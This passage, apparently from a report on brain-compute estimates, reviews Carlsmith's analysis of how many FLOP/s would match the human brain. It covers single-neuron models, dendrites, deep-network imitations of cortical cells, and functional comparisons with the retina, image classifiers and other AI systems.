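- Izhikevich model: 13 FLOPs × 1,000 steps per second × 10^11 neurons = about 10^15 FLOP/s;
- Hodgkin-Huxley model: 120 FLOPs × 10,000 steps per second × 10^11 neurons = about 10^17 FLOP/s;
- deep network: about 10^7 operations × 1,000 steps per second × 10^11 neurons = about 10^21 FLOP/s.

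The compute estimates for the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models come from a comparison Izhikevich published in 2004, and Carlsmith did not verify them. The actual compute needed also depends on the programming and the size of the time step. In 1998 Hansel and colleagues found that some networks of very simple neurons needed steps of about 0.001 milliseconds to synchronise correctly, which would take a thousand times as much computation as one-millisecond steps. But Chris Eliasmith typically uses one-millisecond steps, and his simulated networks can recognise handwritten numbers and predict sequences.

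A model that uses little compute might leave out something important. Izhikevich points out that the simplest spiking model, which fires when its accumulated input reaches a threshold, can't reproduce some common behaviour of cortical neurons, such as firing quickly when an input begins and then slowing down. His own model does this with 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond. If it were adequate for the whole brain, computing when neurons fire would by itself take slightly more than 10^15 FLOP/s, unless the computer could skip some of the steps.

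The Hodgkin-Huxley model's extra detail may also be unnecessary. Dong Song told Carlsmith that the effects of its ion channels overlap a great deal, so fewer equations should produce the same behaviour. Christiano could not think of a function for which the model's extra properties would make it a more useful building block than simpler models.

### What dendrites add

All of these point models leave out the dendrites or treat them as wires that carry inputs to the cell body. But in real dendrites, two inputs together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects, and dendrites can produce their own spikes. In 2017, Moore and colleagues recorded from dendrites in living rats and found that they spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies. Since spikes use scarce energy, dendritic spikes presumably do something useful.

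A single dendrite can compute exclusive or (XOR), which means responding to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. A single threshold unit cannot compute this function, and an artificial network of ordinary threshold units needs more than one layer to do so. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, describes the dendritic spikes that make this possible, which are largest when the input is just strong enough to trigger them and weaker when it is stronger.

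Dario Amodei, the technical adviser whose arguments prompted Carlsmith's project, suggested a reason why dendrites might still add little to the total. Many dendritic operations amount to adding up a group of inputs and applying a non-linear function to the sum. Because a dendrite branches like a tree, the number of these functions can't exceed the number of inputs.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing one FLOP for each addition and ten for each non-linear function. A point neuron then takes 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs. A neuron with ten dendritic sub-units, each with 100 inputs, takes 10 × (100 + 10) FLOPs in the dendrites and another 20 in the cell body, for a total of 1,120, or 11% more than the point neuron. Even with one sub-unit for every input, the most a dendritic tree can have, the dendrites would add about 11 times the point neuron's FLOPs.

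Unlike the 10^13 to 10^17 range for synapses, these totals assume that the computer adds all 1,000 inputs at every time step. If each input receives one spike per second, only one spike arrives in an average millisecond, and adding it takes one FLOP. The other 120 FLOPs in the model with ten sub-units might still be necessary every millisecond, because the effects of earlier spikes are fading. For 10^11 neurons, they come to 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. With 100 sub-units per neuron, the total would be 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s. So the tree argument implies that dendrites add limited compute compared with a model that updates every synapse at every step, but it is much weaker support for the claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough.

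The argument also assumes that signals mostly flow from the branches to the cell body, but dendritic spikes can travel back up the branches. Several of the specialists Carlsmith consulted were sympathetic to the argument, while Shaul Druckmann was sceptical.

Some experiments on simulated neurons suggest that a few sub-units are enough to model a neuron. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) predicted the firing of a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, using a network with one layer for the dendrites and one for the cell body. It explained 94% of the variance, compared with 82% for a single layer. But they were predicting firing rates averaged over time. Predicting the millisecond at which each spike occurs is harder, and Beniaguev and colleagues used a much larger network to do it.

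### A seven-layer network for one neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues took their data from a computer model of a neuron, not a living cell. The model, developed by Hay and colleagues in 2011, represents a pyramidal cell in layer 5 of the rat cortex. It divides the cell into many compartments and tracks the voltage and ion channels in each one. Beniaguev's team sent random patterns of spikes to the model's 1,278 inputs and recorded the voltage at the cell body and the spikes the model produced. They then trained artificial networks to predict both, millisecond by millisecond, from the input spikes alone.

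The network in their 2020 preprint had seven layers with 128 channels each, and each channel combined signals from a window of recent time steps. The network's average error for the voltage was 0.71 millivolts, and it explained 94.6% of the variance. For spikes, its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.9911. This is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the published 2021 version, the depth needed is between five and eight layers.

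An AUC of 0.9911 is less impressive than it looks, because spikes are rare. A neuron firing once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for every one with a spike. With this AUC, the network would on average score about nine of those silent milliseconds higher than the one with the spike. Some of the nine may be right next to the spike, in which case the network has only got the timing slightly wrong.

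Most of the difficulty came from one type of synaptic receptor, the NMDA receptor. It lets current through only if a neurotransmitter has bound to it and the voltage nearby is already raised, so inputs that arrive together on the same stretch of dendrite can strengthen each other. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. An earlier preprint by Beniaguev and colleagues found that a single hidden unit was enough for a simple threshold neuron.

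Carlsmith calculates how much computation the seven-layer network needs from its connections. The first layer takes 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels, or 5.7 million operations that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. The other six layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million. Together, the layers take about 9.2 million operations every millisecond, or roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron, counting multiplications and additions separately. For 10^11 neurons, that is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or two million times 10^15. The figure in the list above is half as large because it counts each multiplication and addition pair as one operation.

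The number of layers has little effect on this amount of computation. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a later study that trained a similar network, notes that the original network's accuracy had almost levelled off at four layers. But using four layers instead of seven would save less than a fifth of the computation, because the first layer accounts for so much of it. Even the one-layer network that worked for the neuron model without NMDA receptors would take 5.7 million multiplications and additions every millisecond if it used the same window of 35 steps.

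Counting artificial neurons can be misleading for the same reason. ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research centre where Beniaguev's team worked, describes the result in *In the Spotlight* as 600 to 900 artificial neurons for one cortical neuron, but the computing power needed depends on the 9.2 million connections between them.

Beniaguev and colleagues say the size of their network is only an upper bound, since a much smaller one might imitate the cell equally well. They made their data available so that others could look for a smaller network. The bound applies to this simulation at this accuracy. A more detailed simulation or a higher standard of accuracy could require a larger network.

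### Much smaller models of the same cell

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used the same data and matched the accuracy with far fewer parameters. They suspected the original network was so large because its design was a poor fit for the problem. It had to work out the cell's state from a long window of past inputs, whereas a real neuron carries its recent history in its voltage and chemical concentrations.

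The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron has about 20 memory values, each fading at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates them using their current values and the latest inputs. This model needed about 53,000 parameters to reach an AUC of 0.991, the threshold Beniaguev and colleagues had proposed for a sufficiently good fit.

A second version, Branch-ELM, first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses and passes only the totals for 45 branches to the small network. It crossed the threshold with 8,104 parameters, and in one variant with 5,329. This is good evidence for part of Amodei's argument, since simple sums within each branch were enough. But the non-linear steps afterwards were essential, because removing the hidden layer made the predictions much worse. Branch-ELM also needs accurate information about which synapses are neighbours, and it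 lost accuracy when the researchers scrambled this.

Spieler and colleagues show the FLOPs of these models only in a chart, but the parameter counts allow a rough estimate. If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, a brain of 10^11 neurons needs the number of parameters per neuron × 2 × 1,000 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

| Model of the layer 5 cell | Parameters | AUC for spikes | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
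|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold neuron | 1,280 | 0.9117 | 2.6 × 10^17 |
| Branch-ELM, smallest | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| ELM | 53,000 | above 0.991 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5.3 × 10^19 |
| Seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 0.9911 | 1.8 × 10^21 |

The smallest Branch-ELM improves on the seven-layer network by a factor of about 1,700. This improvement came from a better design alone, within two years of the seven-layer network's publication, which is a strong reason not to treat 10^21 as the computing power that neurons need.

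The figures in the table are still too high for a computer that can skip idle synapses. In the full ELM, about 51,000 of the 53,000 parameters connect the 1,278 inputs to 40 hidden units. The effect of a spike fades equally fast at every synapse, so a program could keep one fading total for each hidden unit and add to it only when a spike arrives. The remaining 2,000 or so parameters would take about 4,000 FLOPs every millisecond, or 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

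Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron as a large cortical cell, but most neurons are in the cerebellum, where cells tend to have few synapses. Counting only the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum reduces the total to about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Cerebellar neurons would add to that total, but less per cell.

This estimate is within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, but it is 70 times 10^15. It could fall again, because Spieler and colleagues did not establish that their smallest model was the smallest possible. Still, 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough only if a model that needs much less computation can imitate these cells, or if the brain's performance does not depend on the exact millisecond of every spike.

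### Human neurons are harder to imitate

The layer 5 cell came from a rat. Human cortical neurons have larger dendritic trees, and some studies have found that their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Idan Segev, who co-wrote the seven-layer study, and his group have since compared the two species. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (a preprint of work that appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026), Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues trained a network of fixed size to imitate detailed models of 12 human and 12 rat neurons. Because the network's size was fixed, they took a worse fit to mean a more complex neuron.

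They turned the AUC into a Functional Complexity Index:

index = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ log10(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The index is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. The human neurons averaged 0.3803 and the rat neurons 0.2244. These averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network made ranking errors about twice as often for the human cells. The Hugging Face page *FCI neuron TCNs*, where the researchers released their trained networks, lists the result for each cell, and every human neuron scored higher than every rat neuron.

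The total area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the index and explained 74% of its variation. Synapses also contributed to the difference between the species, which shrank but did not disappear when the researchers gave both species rat synapses. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review of this research, reports that a human cell from the upper layers of the cortex was harder to fit than its rat counterpart at every network depth tested, so depth did not explain the difference.

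This result is hard to turn into a whole-brain figure. The fixed network has only three layers, but its 59-megabyte file implies about 15 million weights at four bytes each. Running one such network for each of 10^11 neurons would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s. However, the network was used to measure the neurons' complexity and wasn't chosen for efficiency. Twice the error also doesn't mean twice the computation. The result is a reason to raise estimates based on rat cells, such as the 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s from the ELM model, but finding out by how much would require fitting small models of several sizes to the human cells.

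### Whether neurons use this complexity

A network that can predict a neuron's behaviour can usually do many things the neuron can't. Carlsmith's example is a supercomputer that simulates a hurricane. The supercomputer can also do accounts or play chess, which a hurricane can't. Similarly, engineers can adjust the seven-layer network's 9.2 million weights to produce a huge variety of functions. The neuron behaves like the network with one particular setting of those weights, and it can learn only by changing its own synapses and channels.

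As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a real layer 5 neuron to do something that normally takes a deep network, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do a lot of useful computation. Christiano was very sceptical that it would work.

Spieler and colleagues also trained a single ELM neuron, their artificial neuron, to add two spoken digits. They used digits that Cramer and colleagues had encoded as spikes in 2020 and joined them in pairs. The neuron succeeded, but it needed 186,000 parameters, or 67,000 with branches, compared with 53,000 for the version that imitated the cortical cell. They trained it with a method that biological neurons probably can't use, and they warn against drawing conclusions from it about what real neurons can learn.

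Sometimes the useful part of a neuron's behaviour is simple. Locusts jump away from objects that are about to hit them, and one neuron involved in this appears to use the electrical properties of its dendrites and cell body to take logarithms, multiply and add. A detailed simulation of the cell would take a lot of computation, but a computer could do the same arithmetic directly in a few operations. It's unclear how many neurons in the human cortex would allow such a shortcut, since in most cases neuroscientists don't know what the cell is for.

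If complex neurons give the brain an advantage, artificial networks built from them might show it. British Friends of the Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), a press release about the human neuron study, suggests that the study could inspire AI systems made of more powerful units. In Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, said of the earlier seven-layer result that it was an open question whether there was any computational advantage.

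*Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes networks of ELM neurons in which the experimenters could vary the number of neurons and the complexity of each one separately. Increasing either improved performance. With the total number of parameters fixed, the best networks had neurons of intermediate complexity. This suggests that, at least in this type of network, using some of the parameters to make each neuron more complex works better than using them all to add more of the simplest neurons. It doesn't show that a computer needs complex units to match a brain, because a larger number of simple units may be able to do the same work.

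### Predicting real neurons

All the figures for the seven-layer network and its successors come from imitating simulated cells, and nobody knows exactly how closely the simulations match real neurons. Other researchers have tried to predict the spikes of living neurons, usually with models that need much less computation.

Naud and colleagues (2014) injected a randomly varying current into both the cell body and the main dendrite of layer 5 pyramidal cells in a dish, and predicted the spikes with a two-compartment model. On average, 50% of the predicted and actual spikes coincided. But a neuron doesn't respond identically to the same current twice, so no model could be expected to reach 100%. Adjusted for this, the score was 72%, close to the 76% that the best models had reached when the current went only into the cell body.

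Gerstner and Naud (2009) report that a simple threshold model whose threshold moves after each spike predicted 59.6% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell and 81.6% of those of an interneuron, a type of cell that mostly acts on its neighbours. The cells were in a dish and were injected with random current. Gerstner and Naud also describe a threshold model that predicted 90.5% of the spiking of a neuron in a living animal that was looking at images. That neuron was in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex.

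Song and colleagues (2007) recorded from the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, while rats did a memory task. Their model used the spikes entering one region to predict the spikes of that region's cells, millisecond by millisecond, with about 95% accuracy. Percentages like these are hard to compare because they depend on how the predictions are scored. For example, if a cell fires once a second, a model that never predicted a spike would be right in 99.9% of milliseconds.

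A model that accurately predicts a neuron's responses in a brain slice may not do so in a living brain, where the neuron constantly receives background activity that is almost absent in slices. Injecting current into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, so a model can do well without capturing anything they do. Some dendritic effects occur only when inputs arrive close together in time and on the same branch. Experimenters can't yet deliver arbitrary patterns of input to a whole dendritic tree, or record all the inputs a neuron receives in a living animal.

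There is also no agreed standard for how accurate a neuron model's predictions have to be. Neuroscientists still dispute whether the brain relies on the timing of individual spikes or mostly on the firing rate, meaning how many spikes occur over a longer period. Timing clearly matters in some places, such as the owl's auditory system. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts, though not all. If he is right, a model would not have to match every spike to do the brain's tasks in those contexts, so a computer could take longer time steps and simpler models might be enough.

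A model could also score highly without capturing what matters in a neuron's signals. Someone might predict the volume, rhythm and turn-taking of a conversation quite well without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus told Carlsmith that the usual statistical measures don't take account of what a signal means to the animal. A model of vision could predict nearly all of a neuron's spikes and still miss the ones that signal a tiger in the bushes.

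## Scaling up from one part of the brain: the functional method

The functional method avoids the question of how complicated neurons are by starting from an artificial system that does the same job as a part of the brain:

whole-brain FLOP/s = FLOP/s that reproduce the part's function ÷ the part's share of the brain

For example, if 10^10 FLOP/s did everything that 0.1% of the brain does, the whole brain's tasks would take 10^13 FLOP/s.

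The functional method can go wrong in three ways. The artificial system may do the job less well than the brain does. That part of the brain may also have other jobs, so that only a fraction of it corresponds to the artificial system. Both errors make the estimate too low. The part may also not be typical, so that the rest of the brain needs more or less computing power for its size.

The task also has to be one that brains are good at. Carlsmith notes that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head uses a lot of spikes, while a computer needs only one FLOP. If the multiplication took you 100 seconds and used 1% of your brain, the functional method would give an estimate of one FLOP/s for the whole brain. Vision is a fairer test, because animals have always had to recognise food and predators. Carlsmith therefore concentrates on the retina and the visual cortex.

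### Moravec's retina

The retina is a thin sheet of cells at the back of the eye that detects light and starts to process the image. About a million ganglion cells send its output to the brain, each signalling about one patch of the image along its own fibre in the optic nerve. The retina is one of the best understood circuits in the nervous system.

Hans Moravec worked on robot vision, so he knew how much computation it took to find edges and movement in a video image. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treats each ganglion cell as detecting an edge or a movement in its patch about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so the retina's work would take:

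10^6 ganglion cells × 100 instructions × 10 detections per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying his estimate for the retina by 100,000 gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. He counted computer instructions, not FLOPs, but Carlsmith compares the two directly.

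Merkle made a similar calculation in 1989. He also assumed 100 operations per detection, but 100 detections per second, which gave 10^10 operations per second for the retina. He then scaled up by the number of neurons in the brain. Estimates of that number ranged from 10^10 to 10^12 at the time, so his result ranged from 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. The modern count of 86 billion neurons would give about 9 × 10^12.

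Moravec chose ten images per second because people can't tell individual frames apart at higher rates. But he acknowledged that they can still see flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, and using that rate would multiply his estimate by five.

A bigger problem is that Moravec's 10^9 estimate covers only edge and motion detection, and the retina does more than that. It anticipates where a moving object will be and signals when an expected flash doesn't come. It also adapts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day and helps suppress vision during rapid eye movements. Neuroscientists may not have found all of the retina's functions yet.

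### From the retina to the brain

In the mid-1980s, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and estimated 10^13 operations per second for the brain, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose to 10^14. He argued that the brain could have had more, smaller neurons for the same energy and materials, so the number of neurons is a poor measure of how much computation it does. Anders Sandberg objected that the brain and retina have different structures and constraints, and he preferred to count neurons.

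Carlsmith tries five ways of scaling up Moravec's 10^9:

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 times | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 times | 4 × 10^12 |
| Mass | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 times | 10^14 to 10^15 |

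The ranges for mass and volume are wide because the sources disagree about the retina's size. Moravec used a weight of 0.02 grams, and Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated 0.4 grams. With Sarpeshkar's measurements, scaling by volume gives about 4 × 10^12, which is less than Moravec got by counting neurons. The highest estimates, based on synapses, depend on Sarpeshkar's figure of a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith doesn't know where that figure came from.

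None of these estimates is above 10^15 FLOP/s. If 10^9 FLOP/s is roughly right for the retina, and the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size, 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

The retina may not be typical of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, and its cells have fewer connections. Signals in the retina mostly travel in one direction, while the cortex has many loops. The retina also has to fit inside the eye and let light through to the cells that detect it.

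But not all of these differences imply that the rest of the brain needs more computing power for its size than the retina. Moravec argued that because vision is so important, evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that it isn't particularly simple compared with other circuits and probably has a hundred types of cell. Of these differences, Carlsmith worries most about learning, which could take a lot of computation that an estimate based on the retina would miss.

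### Networks that predict retinal cells

More recent models of the retina need far more computing power than Moravec's. In 2017 Batty and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, to predict the spikes of primate ganglion cells. It captured about 80% of the variance that a model could explain. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, on ganglion cells from salamanders. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, against a limit of about 0.8 set by the cells' reliability.

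Batty's network uses about 10^5 FLOPs for every 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes that each ganglion cell needs its own copy, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for a million cells. That is 100,000 times Moravec's estimate, which works out to 1,000 calculations per second for each cell.

The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell. Most of this goes on the first layer, which processes the image and can serve many cells at once, so the amount per cell depends on how many cells share a network:

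- with ten cells, about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell, or 2 × 10^15 for the whole retina;
- with 676 cells, about 3 × 10^7 per cell, or 3 × 10^13 for the whole retina;
- with 2,500 cells, about 10^7 per cell, or 10^13 for the whole retina.

In an actual experiment, one network typically serves ten cells. Stephen Baccus, one of the researchers, could easily imagine a network that served 676 or 2,500. Carlsmith uses 2,500 but says he has no clear way to choose. If only ten cells could share a network, the retina alone would need more than 10^15 FLOP/s.

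Scaling up to the whole brain with Carlsmith's choices gives 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s from the salamander network and 10^17 to 10^20 from Batty's. The lowest of these estimates is ten times 10^15.

These could still be underestimates. The researchers trained the networks on a narrow set of black-and-white images, no larger than 50 by 50 pixels. The models don't adapt to changes in light, although Meister thought a few extra variables could handle this. They also predict each cell separately, but it may be necessary to reproduce how the responses of different cells vary together.

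Carlsmith nevertheless treats the high figures as only weak evidence. Researchers chose the size of each network, and nobody has shown that a much smaller one would fail. These first successful models, like the network that imitated a cortical neuron, may be far from the most efficient ones. Carlsmith also finds the gap between these figures and Moravec's suspicious. If Moravec was right about edges and motion, as the neuroscientist Barak Pearlmutter expected, the functions Moravec left out would have to take 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as the ones he included.

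Part of the gap may arise because the tasks differ. Moravec estimated the computation needed to extract useful information from an image, while the networks predict the spikes of particular cells. Some vision systems process ten colour images a second with about 10^10 FLOP/s, half of what the salamander network uses on much smaller grey images. These systems probably do some of the retina's work, such as finding edges, and they also recognise objects.

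### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The cortex does much more varied work than the retina, so an estimate based on part of the cortex should represent the whole brain better. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at V1, an area where many neurons respond to edges and lines. Later areas, including V4 and the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, respond to more complex shapes and to objects. Dario Amodei suggested comparing these areas with artificial networks that recognise objects.

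There is some evidence that image classifiers and the visual cortex process images in similar ways. The early layers of image classifiers contain edge detectors like those in V1. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues took a network trained only to categorize objects and used the activity of its units to predict the activity of neurons in monkey IT. The predictions accounted for about 50% of the variance that wasn't noise. In 2019 Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images that made V4 neurons fire faster than they do for natural images.

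Carlsmith bases his estimate on EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier designed to need little computation. Its top five labels included the correct one for 95% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard set with 1,000 categories. One person who tried the same task scored 94.9%. The network uses about 10^9 FLOPs per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s.

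Next, he needs to know how much of the brain does this work. He puts the visual cortex at 10^9 to 10^10 neurons, or 1% to 10% of the brain's total. Since the visual cortex does much more than classify images, he counts only a small fraction of it. He also multiplies the network's FLOP/s by 10 to 1,000 to cover what it does worse than a person:

| Estimate | Share of the visual cortex | Share of the brain | Increase over 10^10 FLOP/s | FLOP/s for the brain |
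|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In the middle row, the improved classifier needs 10^12 FLOP/s. Matching the whole brain then takes 10^15 FLOP/s if the classifier replaces 0.1% of the brain, or 10^16 if it replaces 0.01%.

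The middle row's estimate of 10^15 depends on the visual cortex having 10 billion neurons. The whole cortex has only about 16 billion, and Carlsmith thinks 10 billion looks too high for the visual cortex. With fewer neurons, the visual cortex would be a smaller share of the brain, and the estimate would rise above 10^15. But most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, so measuring the share by volume, energy or synapses instead might make it larger and lower the estimate.

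The increase of 10 to 1,000 times is mostly guesswork. The factor of ten comes from comparing the optic nerve's million fibres with the network's roughly 150,000 input values. The factor of 100 is roughly the extra computation used by BiT-L, a larger network that copes better with unfamiliar pictures. Image classifiers can do much worse on pictures unlike those they were trained on. The accuracy of earlier networks fell by 40 to 45% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows objects in less predictable ways. BiT-L reached 80% when allowed five guesses per picture. Carlsmith writes that he basically pulled the last factor of ten out of thin air.

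People can also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, including particular faces and their own coffee mugs. Networks that locate several objects in a picture need more computation than those that only label it. One such network, EfficientDet-D7, takes 3 × 10^11 FLOPs per picture, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. At ten pictures a second, and using the middle estimate for the share of the brain being replaced, this alone gives 3 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. However, a system that does more should probably count as replacing a larger share.

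The share is even harder to estimate. Activity in a mouse's V1 depends partly on how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in monkey V1 in 2019 and found that the image explained more than 15% of the variance in only about half of them. In those neurons, the image explained about 28% of the variance on average, and a network trained to classify images could predict roughly half of that. If we count the other neurons as zero, classifiers explain about 7% of the variance in V1 (0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5).

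If the share is 7% of V1, V1 has 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons, and the middle adjustment of 100 times is used, the estimate becomes about 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This is close to 10^15, but explaining variance in neural activity is not the same as replacing the computation behind it. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording warned Carlsmith that a trivial fact about a computer could explain half the variance in the activity of its transistors.

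There may be no correct share. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The wheelbarrow doesn't do a definite portion of what legs do, so even "at least a millionth" is an unfounded answer.

For these reasons, he gives the visual cortex estimates less weight than those based on counting events at synapses, but he takes them as weak evidence that the mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s isn't much too low. A whole-brain estimate well above 10^17 would require assuming that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about 0.1% of the FLOP/s needed to replace 1% of V1.

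### Drexler's petaFLOP/s

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) used the functional method to argue for 10^15 FLOP/s. According to AI Impacts, he concluded from several comparisons between AI systems and the brain that a machine running at that speed, one petaFLOP/s, exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

His method compares the fraction of a petaFLOP/s machine that an AI system needs to do a task with the fraction of the brain's activity that a person uses to do a similar task. If the AI system needs the smaller fraction, the machine has more capacity than the brain for that kind of work.

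Baidu's Deep Speech 2 could transcribe English and Mandarin about as accurately as people, using roughly 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker. Drexler assumed that recognizing speech takes more than a thousandth of the brain, which puts the whole brain at no more than 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's neural translation system needed 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. Drexler assumed that translation takes about a hundredth of the brain, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

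Drexler's conclusion can hold even if these shares are far off. For Deep Speech 2, a petaFLOP/s is enough as long as speech recognition uses at least a millionth of the brain, or about 86,000 neurons. For translation, the minimum is a ten-thousandth, or about 8.6 million neurons. EfficientNet-B2 needs a hundred-thousandth of a petaFLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second, so the minimum for image classification is a hundred-thousandth of the brain, or about 860,000 neurons. Carlsmith's low figure for V1 alone is 300 million neurons, well above that minimum.

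The more doubtful assumption is that the systems do what the brain does with those neurons. A listener writes down words but also recognises the speaker, notices the tone of voice and understands what the person means. If matching human translation in full took 100 times as much computing power as Google's system used, the estimate for the brain would rise from 10^13 to 10^15, which would eliminate Drexler's margin. Evolution also did not shape the brain to translate, just as it did not shape it to do mental arithmetic, so the brain may use far more resources than translation requires.

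An average over the tasks on Drexler's list is also likely to be too low for the brain as a whole, because the list covers only tasks that AI systems could do well in 2019. Those tasks needed an affordable amount of computing power, and any ability that needs much more would have been missing.

Ray Kurzweil made a similar comparison in 2005 with software that located the sources of sounds. It needed 10^11 calculations per second, and he assumed it did the work of 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith listed Kurzweil's and Drexler's figures but did not check them.

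### Whether better vision models are more like the cortex

In 2020 it was reasonable to hope that the comparison with the visual cortex would improve as networks did, because more accurate classifiers had generally predicted the activity of visual neurons better. Carlsmith noted, however, that this relationship was weaker among the most accurate classifiers.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested this by training more than 600 networks with different designs, sizes and amounts of data. The ventral stream is the pathway from V1 to IT that the brain uses to recognise objects. They measured how well each network predicted recordings from monkey neurons, and how closely its mistakes resembled those of primates. On both measures, 1 is the best possible score. They fitted a curve to each, where c is the training compute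 divided by 10^13 FLOPs:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × c^−0.16

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × c^−0.06

The neural score levels off at 0.48, so more training compute will not get these networks even halfway to a perfect match. The behavioural score keeps rising towards 1, but ten times as much training compute closes only about 13% of the remaining gap. If that trend continued, a score of 0.9 would take about 10^32 FLOPs of training, far more than any of the networks used.

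However, the brain estimates measure the compute needed to run a system, not to train it, and that depends more on the system's size. Gokce and Schrimpf found that making networks larger helped less than giving them more data. With the full training data, the average of the neural and behavioural scores levelled off at about 0.44 as the networks grew.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the match with neurons gets worse once networks exceed about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Networks improved as models of IT up to that point, where the best explained roughly half the variance. The researchers saw the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks on a second set of recordings. About 30% of these networks classified images as accurately as people. EVA-02, a network from 2023, did better than people but matched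 the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

Similarly, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares 43 networks with recordings from macaque V4 and IT. It measures whether a network and the monkey's neurons lean towards the same answer on the same image. More accurate networks agreed less with the neurons (correlation −0.70).

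The difference between levelling off and getting worse may come from the choice of networks. Gokce and Schrimpf trained theirs under controlled conditions, while the other two studies used existing networks, and many of those that Linsley and colleagues tested were trained on much larger collections of images. Linsley and colleagues also found that the most accurate networks relied on different parts of an image than people do, such as the background or a watermark. So a network's mistakes can become more like people's even though it uses different evidence.

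These results weaken the estimate based on the visual cortex. The similarity between classifiers and neurons was the main reason to think that a classifier replaces a particular share of the cortex. The best networks still explain only about half the variance in IT, about the same as in 2014, which gives no reason to prefer Carlsmith's 1% to a share ten times larger or smaller.

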